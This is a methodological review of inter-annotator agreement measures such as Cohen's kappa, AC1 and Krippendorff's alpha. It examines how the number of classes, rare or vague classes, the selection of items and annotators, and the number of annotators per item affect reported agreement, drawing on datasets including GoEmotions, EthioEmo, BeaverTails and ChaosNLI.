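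In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues (2010) had about six trained annotators use WordNet senses to label 100 sentences for each of ten words. Agreement varied widely between the words, but it didn't correlate with the number of senses listed or the number annotators used. It correlated somewhat with how easily annotators confused the senses. Ten words are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the number of senses listed, though the result fits what Brown and colleagues found with 40 words.

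### An experiment with known answers

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports the controlled experiment behind part of the researchers' case against kappa. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the correct answers.

The researchers varied the number of classes (2, 4, 6 or 8), the difficulty (eight levels, with the two longest bars differing by one to eight pixels) and the split of items between two classes (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1). Each of the 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 combinations had four rating sessions, for a total of 384. Each session consisted of 100 pairs of answers drawn from a pool of 9,950 real pairs. Filling all the sessions would require using each pair about four times on average, so they provide less evidence than 384 separate experiments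 would.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated true reliability by subtracting true chance agreement from raw agreement. They had designed the bars so that people would guess only between the two longest. Two people guessing between two options are as likely to agree on the right one as on the wrong one, so the researchers took true chance agreement to be twice the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong answer.

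| Classes (K) | True reliability | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.701 | 0.232 | 0.402 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.678 | 0.230 | 0.571 | 0.621 |
| 6 | 0.557 | 0.676 | 0.241 | 0.612 | 0.644 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.686 | 0.257 | 0.641 | 0.664 |

Raw agreement, kappa and true reliability hardly changed with the number of classes, but S rose by 0.24 and AC1 by 0.19. The extra classes were bars so short that people rarely chose them. Even with eight classes, only 5.5% of the answers fell on a short bar. The experiment confirms, with real answers, Scott's objection that unused classes inflate S. It can't show what happens when a team adds classes that annotators use or confuse.

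#### How accurate each coefficient was

The experiment's main aim was to compare seven measures of agreement with true reliability, which averaged 0.555. One of the measures, Perreault and Leigh's index, is the square root of S.

| Measure | Variation in true reliability explained | Average value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 0.685 | 0.130 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.600 | 0.093 |
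| S | 69% | 0.556 | 0.096 |
| Perreault and Leigh's index | 60% | 0.726 | 0.180 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 31% | 0.241 | 0.323 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Scott's pi | 31% | 0.237 | 0.327 |

Raw agreement best indicated which sessions were more reliable, and AC1 came closest to the true values. S was almost exactly right on average, but only because its underestimates with two classes offset its overestimates with more.

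Pi, kappa and alpha did worst on both counts. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is because they estimate chance agreement from how unevenly people use the classes. Kappa averaged 0.372 when the items were evenly divided and 0.044 when 99% of them belonged to one class, although true reliability was almost the same (0.550 and 0.560). Chance agreement actually depended on difficulty, which none of the coefficients takes into account. It was 0.02 for the easiest bars and 0.38 for the hardest.

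#### In defence of kappa

Part of kappa's apparent error comes from the definition of true reliability. Suppose two people judge independently and each is right with probability a. Both are right with probability a² and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². By the researchers' definition,

true reliability = a² + (1 − a)² − 2(1 − a)² = 2a − 1

In the guessing model described earlier, true reliability is s, the probability that one person knows the answer. With two equally common classes, kappa is (2a − 1)², the probability that both people know it, so kappa should be close to the square of true reliability. Squaring the average true reliability at each of the eight difficulty levels and taking the mean gives 0.36, and the average kappa in the evenly divided sessions was 0.37. Kappa was therefore a good estimate in those sessions of the probability that both people know the answer. Perreault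 and Leigh's index estimates s, and with two classes its average of 0.584 was closer to the true reliability of 0.537 than the average of any other measure. The index did badly overall because unused classes inflate it, as they inflate S.

This doesn't explain the values near zero in the most uneven sessions. A true reliability of 0.555 corresponds to people who are right about 78% of the time. If 99 of 100 items belong to the common class, such a person wrongly labels about 22 of those 99 as rare, and has a 78% chance of recognising the one rare item. Only about 3% of their "rare" labels are then correct. A team that wants to find rare items should know this, but can't tell it from a raw agreement of 0.69.

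Hayes and Krippendorff want a value of zero to mean that reliability is absent. By that standard, a kappa of 0.04 reasonably describes labels that barely distinguish the two classes. But it doesn't describe well how accurately people judge bars, which Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure. A team therefore has to decide whether it is assessing the annotators' skill or the usefulness of a particular set of labels.

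The people in the experiment also could not know that one class was rare, because the frequencies varied at random. Annotators labelling a thousand chatbot messages usually notice which topics are rare and may assign them more cautiously. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying such expectations in a follow-up and note that their results come from visual judgements by two raters with at most eight classes.

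### Merging classes on the same items

Several papers from 2026 calculate agreement on the same items with more and with fewer classes. In most, the annotators labelled the items once and the researchers merged classes afterwards. Merging shows which distinctions cause disagreement, but annotators who saw only the shorter list might have answered differently.

Merging classes after annotation can also guarantee high measured agreement. Brown and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Ng, Lim and Foo in which annotators agreed on 57% of word senses. An algorithm then merged the senses they had disagreed about until kappa for a word reached 0.80. No one labelled any text with the merged senses, so the study doesn't show that annotators would agree as well when using them.

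*Beyond the Keyword* (2026) shows that merging two classes can remove many disagreements but raise kappa only slightly. Two native speakers sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety, with raw agreement of 51.1% and a kappa of 0.378. They disagreed most often about whether a post belonged in sociopolitical anxiety or in the residual class for posts that didn't fit elsewhere. Merging these two classes resolves 93 disagreements and raises raw agreement to about 60%, but kappa rises only to 0.403. Both classes were common, so the merger also raised chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula, from about 0.21 to 0.34.

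Kappa was 0.514 for the 513 posts that neither annotator had put in the residual class. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in deciding whether any specific class applied. This figure can't be used to predict agreement without a residual class, because the annotators would then have to assign the other 487 posts to specific classes.

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a part unstated. Merging three classes into two raised Krippendorff's alpha in every batch of texts, by 0.006 in one and by 0.108 in another. But with three classes, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, even though the guidelines were the same. The paper attributes most of this variation to which annotators worked on which batch, so the choice of annotators affected agreement far more than the third class did.

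Raw and chance-corrected agreement can also move in opposite directions when classes are added. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators decided whether a text expressed stigma and, if so, what kind. Raw agreement was 0.66 on the yes-or-no question and 0.61 when each kind of stigma was a separate class alongside "no stigma", while AC1 rose from 0.40 to 0.54. Raw agreement could not have risen, since splitting a class never increases it. The rise in AC1 is harder to interpret, and kappa might not have risen at all. AC1 subtracts less for chance when there are more classes, even if annotators hardly use the extra ones, and its implied chance level here dropped from about 0.43 to 0.15.

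### Ordered scales

Research on rating scales seems to favour more options. In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (1985), Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer simulated pairs of raters who used scales with 2 to 100 points. The raters chose exactly the same point for an average of 30%, 50%, 60% or 70% of 200 cases, depending on the condition. The researchers ran each simulation 10,000 times and measured reliability with a coefficient equivalent to a weighted kappa, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the two ratings.

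Reliability rose most between two and three scale points, continued to rise up to seven, and then almost levelled off. With 60% exact agreement and disagreements balanced in both directions, reliability was 0.54 for seven points and 0.59 for a hundred.

This pattern arises largely because the simulation kept exact agreement constant while the chance level fell from 0.50 on two points to 0.01 on a hundred. With a raw agreement of 0.60, S is 0.20 for two points, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for a hundred, which nearly matches the simulated results. Real raters would probably reach exact agreement much less often on a hundred-point scale than on a two-point one.

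Cicchetti and colleagues say that their findings don't apply to classes without an underlying scale, and give three types of lymphatic cancer as an example. On a scale from mild to severe, extra points divide a single quantity more finely, and a rater who is one point off is still nearly right. Topics have no such order, so labelling a health message "travel" isn't nearly right, and adding "food" to the list doesn't make the measurement more precise. The simulation therefore doesn't support giving annotators seven topics rather than three or thirty.

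Real labels on an ordered scale show that constant exact agreement is unrealistic. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted camera frames by visibility. Two people chose the same class 47% of the time and were within one class of each other 79% of the time. One annotator relabelled 232 frames after three months and changed 54% of the labels. Among the 161 frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% of the new labels were within one class of the old ones, and 89% stayed on the same side of a division into good and poor. The annotator's impression of each frame was fairly stable, but the boundaries they drew between neighbouring classes were not.

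### Question format and the readiness to say yes

In a multi-label task, agreement also depends on how readily annotators add another label. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examines this in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with emotions. Some annotators consistently gave more labels than others, even after adjusting for the items they had seen. Annotators also differed in which neighbouring emotions they treated as the same, and their general readiness to add labels did not fully explain these differences.

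Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each class, instead of offering a "select all that apply" menu, may get annotators to consider every class, but it wouldn't make them equally willing to say yes.

The stigma study shows how large that difference can be with just one yes-or-no question. In its third round, a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's AC1 with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11. With thirty such questions per message, annotators could differ this much on every topic. An experiment on question format should therefore have the same people use both formats, or assign enough people to each at random. Otherwise, a gap between a menu and separate questions may only reflect who answered them.

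## Agreement reported for datasets with many classes

Most published agreement figures come from teams that used a single list of classes and wanted to check their own labels. Readers can't tell from these figures how the same annotators would have done with a shorter or longer list. But when a team reports agreement for each class, readers can see which classes annotators found hard, and whether those classes were rare or vague.

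### Six multi-label datasets

Two of the six datasets compared here are about emotions. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 raters label 58,009 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* introduced EthioEmo, which covers six emotions and "neutral" in four Ethiopian languages. Shaib and colleagues had copy-editors look for seven faults that make a text "slop", a term for low-quality writing typical of AI. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election with five kinds of harmful content. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) covered 14 kinds of harm in a chatbot's answers. In *Multi-Label Topic Model for Financial Textual Data*, Scherrmann (2023) used 20 topics for German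 company announcements.

| Material | K | Annotators per item | Labels per item | Published agreement | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 28 | 3 or 5 | one for 83% of comments | kappa 0.10–0.75 by emotion | labels that at least two raters chose |
| Ethiopian-language texts | 7 | 3 or more | one or more | kappa 0.50–0.66 by language | labels that at least two annotators chose |
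| Possible "slop" | 7 | 3 on a shared sample | none to seven | kappa 0.01–0.18 by fault | none; the analysis pools all marks |
| Election posts | 5 | 3 | none to five | kappa 0.16–0.43 by class | majority for each class |
| Chatbot answers | 14 | 3.34 on average | none to several | 82% raw, for safe or unsafe only | a separate entry for each annotation |
| Company announcements | 20 | 9 on a shared sample, otherwise 1 | 1.7 on average | average kappa 0.69 for sentences, 0.75 for announcements, over 14 of the topics | usually one annotator's labels |

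Three workers labelled each post. Wang and colleagues mention five annotations per post, but these seem to be each worker's five yes-or-no answers.

Ranking these datasets by kappa would not isolate the effect of the number of classes. The 20 financial topics had an average kappa of 0.63 in a first round of sentence labelling, compared with 0.13 for the seven slop faults, but the longer list is very unlikely to explain the higher agreement. Financial topics such as dividends are concrete, and Scherrmann's annotators were finance professors and business students who had attended a training session. The datasets also use different agreement measures. For the same Afan Oromo texts in EthioEmo, agreement is 0.64, 0.66 or 0.76, depending on the coefficient.

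### Fewer emotions and fewer labels in EthioEmo

The EthioEmo team also calculated Cohen's kappa for only four of the seven classes: anger, disgust, sadness and joy.

| Language | Kappa, seven classes | Kappa, four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Afan Oromo | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Somali | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Tigrinya | 0.57 | 0.77 |

*Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* takes the difference as a sign that more classes lower agreement. But the annotators chose from all seven classes in both cases, and only the classes included in the calculation changed. If the overall kappa is a plain average over classes, the three omitted classes (fear, surprise and neutral) averaged about 0.23 in Amharic and 0.17 in Somali, and the comparison shows only that they were harder than the others.

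The annotators for Afan Oromo agreed most and mostly chose one emotion per text, so the paper also concludes that agreement falls as annotators give more labels. But the comparison covers only four languages, each with its own texts and native speakers, so a difference between the groups of annotators could produce the same result.

### Are rare classes less reliable?

Demszky and colleagues found that more frequent emotions in GoEmotions tended to have higher agreement, with clear exceptions. Admiration, for example, is 30 times as frequent as grief and has a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.10 for grief. The table gives two of their measures for eight of the emotions. The correlation compares each rater's answers with the average of the other raters' answers.

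| Emotion | Cohen's kappa | Correlation | Most typical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.65 | thanks, thank |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.45 | love, loved |
| Admiration | 0.47 | 0.54 | great, awesome |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.27 | scared, afraid |
| Remorse | 0.36 | 0.18 | sorry, regret |
| Annoyance | 0.19 | 0.19 | annoying, stupid |
| Approval | 0.19 | 0.39 | agree, not |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.16 | died, rip |

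Fear is rare but has a fairly high kappa, while annoyance is common and has a low one. Agreement tends to be highest for emotions that people express with a fixed word. A comment that contains "thanks" is easy to label, but grief has few words of its own, and recognizing it often depends on context. The raters had little context because they saw each comment without its author or forum.

The choice of measure also affects how individual classes rank. Approval ranks sixth of the 27 emotions by correlation and 21st by kappa, while remorse ranks 21st by correlation and seventh by kappa.

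The 27 kappas average 0.29. Demszky and colleagues nevertheless describe agreement as high, while *Emo Pillars* (2025), which trained emotion classifiers on the data, calls it "rather low". Their favourable view rests partly on a statistical test of whether raters distinguish the emotions, which found 27 separate dimensions on which raters agreed more than chance would explain. With tens of thousands of comments, however, even a weak tendency to agree is enough to pass such a test. Two raters may therefore often disagree about a particular comment even though raters distinguish the 27 emotions overall.

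The election posts show even more clearly that a class's rarity doesn't by itself determine how well annotators agree on it. The second column below gives the share of posts that six language models put in each class, since the human labels had a similar distribution.

| Class | Share of posts | Raw agreement between people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 17–27% | 83% | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 4–9% | 91% | 0.32 |
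| Sensationalism | 19–39% | 68% | 0.23 |
| Speculation | 33–59% | 68% | 0.21 |
| Satire | 4–8% | 92% | 0.16 |

Hate speech and satire are about equally rare and have almost the same raw agreement, but the kappa for hate speech is twice that for satire. Speculation, the most common class, has the second-lowest kappa. Wang and colleagues describe agreement on speculation as relatively high, but their figures for human annotators don't support this.

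They also found that annotators' political views made the most difference for the speculation class, and that more conservative annotators were more likely to see hate speech. Only 6 of the 34 workers called themselves conservative, so a few individuals' habits may account for much of this.

Kappa for a rare class can be high or low, but either figure is very uncertain because there are so few examples. In the second round of Scherrmann's project, nine annotators labelled the same 246 sentences. Only three were about a squeeze-out, in which a majority shareholder forces the others to sell, and kappa for that topic was 0.93. It was 0.74 for "earnings", with 51 sentences, and 0.23 for "guidance", a company's forecast of its own profit, with four. In the first round, which had eleven guidance sentences, kappa for that topic was 0.62.

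### Do vague classes lower the average?

Shaib and colleagues had the three copy-editors decide whether each text was slop overall before marking any faults. All three judged the same 45 news articles and 10 answers to search queries. Cohen's kappa for the overall verdict was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs of editors, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict.

Slop was not rare enough to explain these values, although Shaib and colleagues attribute them partly to its low prevalence. The annotators saw slop in 36% of the texts on average. At that prevalence, two annotators who were each right 90% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.61, compared with 0.64 if half the texts were slop. The published kappa and AC1 values together imply that the pairs agreed on only about 49%, 58% and 55% of the texts.

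Agreement on the seven faults was higher, but how much higher depends on the coefficient. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, because the chance levels of Fleiss' kappa and AC1 add up to 1 when there are two possible answers.

| Fault | Kappa | AC1 | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.18 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 | 71% |
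| Irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Repetitive structure | 0.13 | 0.15 | 57% |
| Incoherence | 0.11 | 0.51 | 68% |
| Unsuitable tone | 0.01 | 0.24 | 57% |

Four of the seven faults pass the AC1 threshold of 0.5 that the paper treats as dependable, but none comes close to 0.5 on kappa. Most of the raw agreement on factual errors comes from texts in which neither copy-editor saw any, and agreement on which texts did have them was weak. Tone, the vaguest of the faults, has the lowest kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on whole sets of faults using MASI, ranges from 0.37 to 0.44 across the three groups of faults.

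One annotator accounts for much of the disagreement. The third copy-editor marked about ten passages per text, while the first marked five and the second three. For factual errors, kappa was 0.51 between the first two but only 0.01 and 0.02 between each of them and the third. The first two agreed better than either other pair on five of the seven faults, but their kappa on the overall verdict was −0.12, so people can agree on what is wrong with a text and still disagree on whether it is bad enough to warrant the label.

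*ATBench* (2026) also found lower agreement on a less concrete question. Three graduate students labelled 50 records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, answering three questions about each. Their answers matched the dataset's final labels 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm that could result, but only 67% of the time for how the agent had failed. The paper attributes the lower figure partly to ambiguity. The same students labelled the same records for all three questions, but each question had its own list of classes, so the length of the lists may also have contributed.

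### Many harm categories, one agreement figure

Datasets for AI safety often have long lists of harms but report agreement only on whether an item is safe. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers checked each pair of a question and a chatbot's answer against 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. A pair was labeled safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label but give no agreement figure for the categories.

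Annotators called 44.64% of the pairs safe, so chance agreement is about 0.51 and corrected agreement is about 0.63. The corrected figure is respectable for a yes-or-no question, but the labels for specific harms could be much less reliable. If one annotator ticks "violence" and another ticks "non-violent unethical behavior", they count as agreeing because both labels mean "unsafe".

The published shares limit how often two annotators could have chosen exactly the same categories. If the 81.68% refers to pairs of annotators, both said "safe" about 35% of the time, so they matched by ticking no categories. Both said "unsafe" another 46% of the time, and their categories may have matched in all, some or none of those cases. Agreement on the full set of harms is therefore between 35% and 82%. Some categories also overlap. "Discrimination" and "hate speech", for example, have a correlation of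 0.41.

*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for checking content against safety policies, cites the 81.68% agreement as evidence that many of the items are inherently borderline. It also describes some of the categories as subjective, including "controversial topics, politics". Both points are plausible, but the agreement figure alone can't show whether the disagreements came from borderline items, subjective categories or careless answers.

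*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a second safety dataset, with 12 core categories of risk, 9 finer ones, and at least three annotations per item. It reports agreement of "approximately 74%" without naming the measure or the labels it refers to, which makes the figure even harder to interpret. If it is raw agreement on an evenly divided safe-or-unsafe question, agreement corrected for chance is 0.48. If it is raw agreement on specific categories with a chance level of 0.10, corrected agreement is 0.71.

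The nine finer categories, unlike the core ones, came from descriptions of risks that annotators could write when they chose "other". Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these descriptions into standard categories, so agreement on those categories would depend on the researchers' sorting as well as on the annotators. For the reference label, a majority vote decided only whether a conversation was safe or unsafe.

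### How selection changes the published figure

#### Removing classes

Demszky and colleagues tested their list of emotions in two pilot rounds totaling 5,000 comments. They then removed boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness, because raters seldom chose them or agreed poorly on them. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the agreement in the final data. They also added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse, mostly because raters kept suggesting them. These six have an average kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the other 21, so adding them lowered the overall average.

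Removing the ten emotions with the lowest kappas after annotation would raise the GoEmotions average from 0.29 to 0.36 without changing any rater's answer. Removing a class before annotation changes the task itself. *MultiProSE* left out disgust because people confuse it with anger, so its kappa of 0.71 for emotions does not reflect one of the hardest distinctions.

Excluding classes doesn't always raise the reported agreement. In his second round, Scherrmann excluded six of the 20 topics because they had fewer than three labelled sentences each. On the 14 he kept, average kappa for sentences rose from 0.62 in the first round to 0.69 in the second. The exclusion didn't contribute to this rise. The six topics had averaged 0.65 in the first round, so leaving them out slightly lowered that round's average, which was 0.63 for all 20. Scherrmann had discussed the difficult topics with the annotators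 between the rounds, which probably helped, although the second sample was small. For whole announcements, average kappa on the 14 topics fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

#### Choosing items

A team can also raise agreement by choosing clearer items or dropping disputed ones. The EthioEmo team used lists of about 280 emotion words per language to find texts, and such texts are probably easier to label than ones that only imply an emotion. New annotators relabelled the disputed texts, and the team excluded any that remained in dispute. The final dataset has 23,321 of the 23,800 texts collected, so the exclusions removed at most about 2%. The choice of texts may have raised agreement more than the exclusions did.

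GoEmotions used a similar procedure. Three raters labelled each comment, and if no two of them shared a label, two more raters joined. At least two raters ended up sharing a label on 94% of the comments. This figure makes agreement look much better than the average kappa of 0.29 does, partly because extra raters make a match more likely even by chance. Suppose raters ignored the comments and each gave one label, choosing "neutral" 26% of the time, as in the real data, and the 27 emotions equally often otherwise. At least two would match on 23% of the comments with three raters and on 54% with five.

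To train models, Demszky and colleagues discarded every label that only one rater had chosen and every comment that then had no label, which left 93% of the data. A label on a comment with five raters could therefore be kept with only two votes. They published every rater's answers for all the comments, including the roughly 4,000 without a shared label, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

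Selecting hard examples can also lower agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) selected prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, kappa was 0.55, even after the researchers merged a four-point harm scale into two classes. The paper describes this moderate value as normal for borderline cases. The same annotators would probably have agreed more on a random sample of prompts.

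#### Choosing annotators and results

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of sentences from the reasoning of AI models, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for one group of annotators and 0.80 for another. All eight annotators had passed a screening test that focused on similar-looking classes, such as "risk acknowledgment" and "performative safety". *MultiProSE* tested 15 candidates, hired the three with the highest scores and discarded work that fell below 70% on items with known answers. These results show that careful people can tell such classes apart, but a team that hires annotators without a test should expect lower agreement.

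Selection has its largest effect in the election dataset. Wang and colleagues give an alpha of 0.62 for human annotators in their introduction, but this averages only the best set of annotations in each class. Over all the sets, mean alpha was 0.21 for sensationalism, 0.18 for hate speech, 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire.

Each set covered only 25 posts, so chance contributes a lot to the highest agreement scores, especially in rare classes. If two workers each mark one post in 25 as satire, their kappa is 1 if they choose the same post and −0.04 if they choose different ones. The published pairwise kappas for satire range from −0.04 to 0.65.

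## Studies that label the same items many times

Most published agreement figures come from two to five annotators per item, which is too few to show how a larger group would answer. A few teams have collected fifty or a hundred answers to each item, and others have rechecked the labels in well-known datasets.

### Five votes against a hundred

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. In two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the third, αNLI, they choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

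Nie and colleagues couldn't use agreement to screen out careless workers, because they wanted to measure genuine disagreement. Instead, they mixed in items on which at least 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of these wrong.

| Dataset | Items relabelled | Votes behind the old label | New majority differs | As a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
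| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| αNLI | 1,532 (all) | 1 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The rates of 25% and 32% apply only to items on which three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label, because the researchers deliberately picked such items from SNLI and MNLI. The figures of 3.8% and 5.1% are minimums because they are calculated as if every other item were unchanged, though no one collected 100 new labels for those items.

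A high rate is expected after a three-to-two vote between two labels, because two votes on each side cancel out and the result is only as reliable as one annotator's label. If 75% of a large group prefers one label, a three-to-two vote favours the other label 25% of the time, just as a single annotator would.

Some of the changes may also come from using different annotators. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither". If only 7% of people would call it definitely correct, three or more out of five would do so about 0.3% of the time. That could happen by chance a few times among 10,000 items, but the new annotators had also gone through much stricter screening.

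Nie and colleagues didn't measure how often a three-person majority would differ from the large group, but when there are only two competing labels, the rate can be calculated from how the large group's votes split.

| Large group's split | One annotator differs | Majority of three differs | Majority of five differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 45% | 43% | 41% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 75–25 | 25% | 16% | 10% |
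| 90–10 | 10% | 3% | 1% |

Five annotators are hardly better than one at finding the majority view on a closely divided item. The majority label is also least informative on such items, since almost half the group disagrees with it.

### How much each extra annotator adds

A team can train a model on the share of annotators who chose each class instead of reducing the votes to one label. CIFAR-10H, an early dataset for this purpose, has ten classes and about 51 annotators per image. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) credits Peterson and colleagues with showing in 2019 that training image classifiers on these shares made them more robust and their confidence better calibrated.

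Kohli then asked how many annotators such training needs. For each training item from the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 labels, and trained a language model on the share of labels each class received. Kohli compared the model's predictions on 467 other items with the answers of all 100 annotators, using two measures. KL divergence measures how far the predicted shares are from the annotators' shares. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is less certain about items on which people disagreed more.

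In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained only on majority labels, and 100% is the score with every available annotator. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The full group for that dataset was 58 annotators.

| Annotators per item (n) | KL divergence, three classes | Entropy correlation, three classes | KL divergence, two classes | Entropy correlation, two classes |
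|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Ten annotators give most of the improvement in estimating the share of people who would choose each class, but learning which items divide people takes 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mainly on the largest share, which a few votes estimate well, while the amount of disagreement also depends on the small shares. If 10% of people would choose a class, the chance that it gets no votes is 73% with three annotators, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

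The shares made little difference to how well the model predicted the majority label. Accuracy was 77.8% with all 100 annotators' shares and 76.9% with majority labels alone, a gap that was not statistically significant.

The percentages are probably somewhat optimistic for small groups, because Kohli used all 100 labels to decide when to stop training. A team with only ten labels per item would have to decide using those ten. Kohli expects the difference between the two measures to appear in other tasks, but not necessarily at the same numbers of annotators.

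#### Polarization

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarization, where annotators form opposing camps instead of spreading around one answer. Their measure is 0 if the distribution of answers along a scale has only one peak and 1 if it has two equally high peaks with nothing between them.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew groups of annotators of different sizes and checked how much the measured polarization varied from one draw to the next. The variation shrank quickly at first but only slightly beyond 20 annotators, so they consider 20 per comment sufficient. Only the two DICES datasets, with about 73 and 123 annotators per conversation, had enough annotators to test groups that large. They know of no other data with so many annotators per item, and can't tell whether the result generalizes.

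The measure would be hard to apply to a list of topics, because it compares each answer with its neighbour on the scale and topics have no order. Rearranging the list could create or remove a second peak without any change in the annotators' labels.

### More items or more annotators per item

A team that can afford 2,500 judgements could label 2,500 messages once or 100 messages 25 times each. If it wants to estimate an average, such as how helpful a chatbot's answers are, the first option is better. Let b be the variance between items and w the variance between annotators who judge the same item. With N items and n independent annotators for each,

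variance of the average = b/N + w/(N × n) = (n × b + w)/(N × n)

For a fixed total N × n, this is smallest when n = 1. In line with this, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings for half as many documents. Its data had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test more than three.

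#### When a hundred responses help

The answer can differ when a team compares two models by how closely they match people's answers on each item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated such comparisons from real rating-scale data, including ratings of how toxic a comment is. Model A drew its ratings from the same distribution as the human annotators, and model B from a slightly altered one. They then tested which combinations of items and responses could reliably show that A was better.

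At a fixed total, giving each item as many as 100 responses made the comparison more reproducible for two metrics:

- Mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean.
- Mean earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one set of ratings would have to move, and how far, to match the other set.

A third metric was the share of items on which A comes closer than B to the human mean. For this metric, adding more items worked better than adding more responses per item. Small changes in the ratings often don't change which of the two is closer, so averaging over more people helps less.

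To see where the benefit comes from, suppose people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1 point and B rates every item 0.2 points too high on average. The table gives the expected difference between the models' mean absolute errors, divided by its standard error. Statistical significance requires a value of about 2.

| Division of 2,500 human ratings | Models' ratings vary as much as people's | Models' ratings are fixed |
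|---|---|---|
| 2,500 items, 1 rating each | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 500 items, 5 ratings each | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 100 items, 25 ratings each | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 25 items, 100 ratings each | 3.3 | 5.5 |

In the middle column, each model rates an item as many times as people do, as in the simulations by Homan and colleagues. With one human rating and one model rating per item, random variation hides most of B's error. Averaging 25 of each makes the error visible, but much of that improvement comes from averaging the models' ratings. If each model always gives the same rating, or the team averages enough of its ratings to get a stable result, how the team divides the human ratings matters far less. The example also assumes that B is equally wrong on every item. If B failed only on certain kinds of messages, the team would need enough items to include them.

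#### The effect of more classes

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) ran similar simulations for classes instead of rating scales. It compared models by accuracy against the plurality label and by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class shares. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes the advice as using more items to measure accuracy and more annotators to capture the range of opinion. It also says that about 1,000 judgements in total can be enough if a team chooses the right balance of items and annotators for its metric.

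The detailed results make the advice on accuracy less certain when there are many classes. The table shows simulations in which one class was more common than the others. For each metric, it gives the number of annotators per item that best separated the two models at the smallest sufficient budget.

| Classes (K) | Best n for accuracy | Total judgements | Best n for total variation | Total judgements |
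|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 500 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 120 | 500 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 12 | 80 | 1,000 | 240 | 250 |

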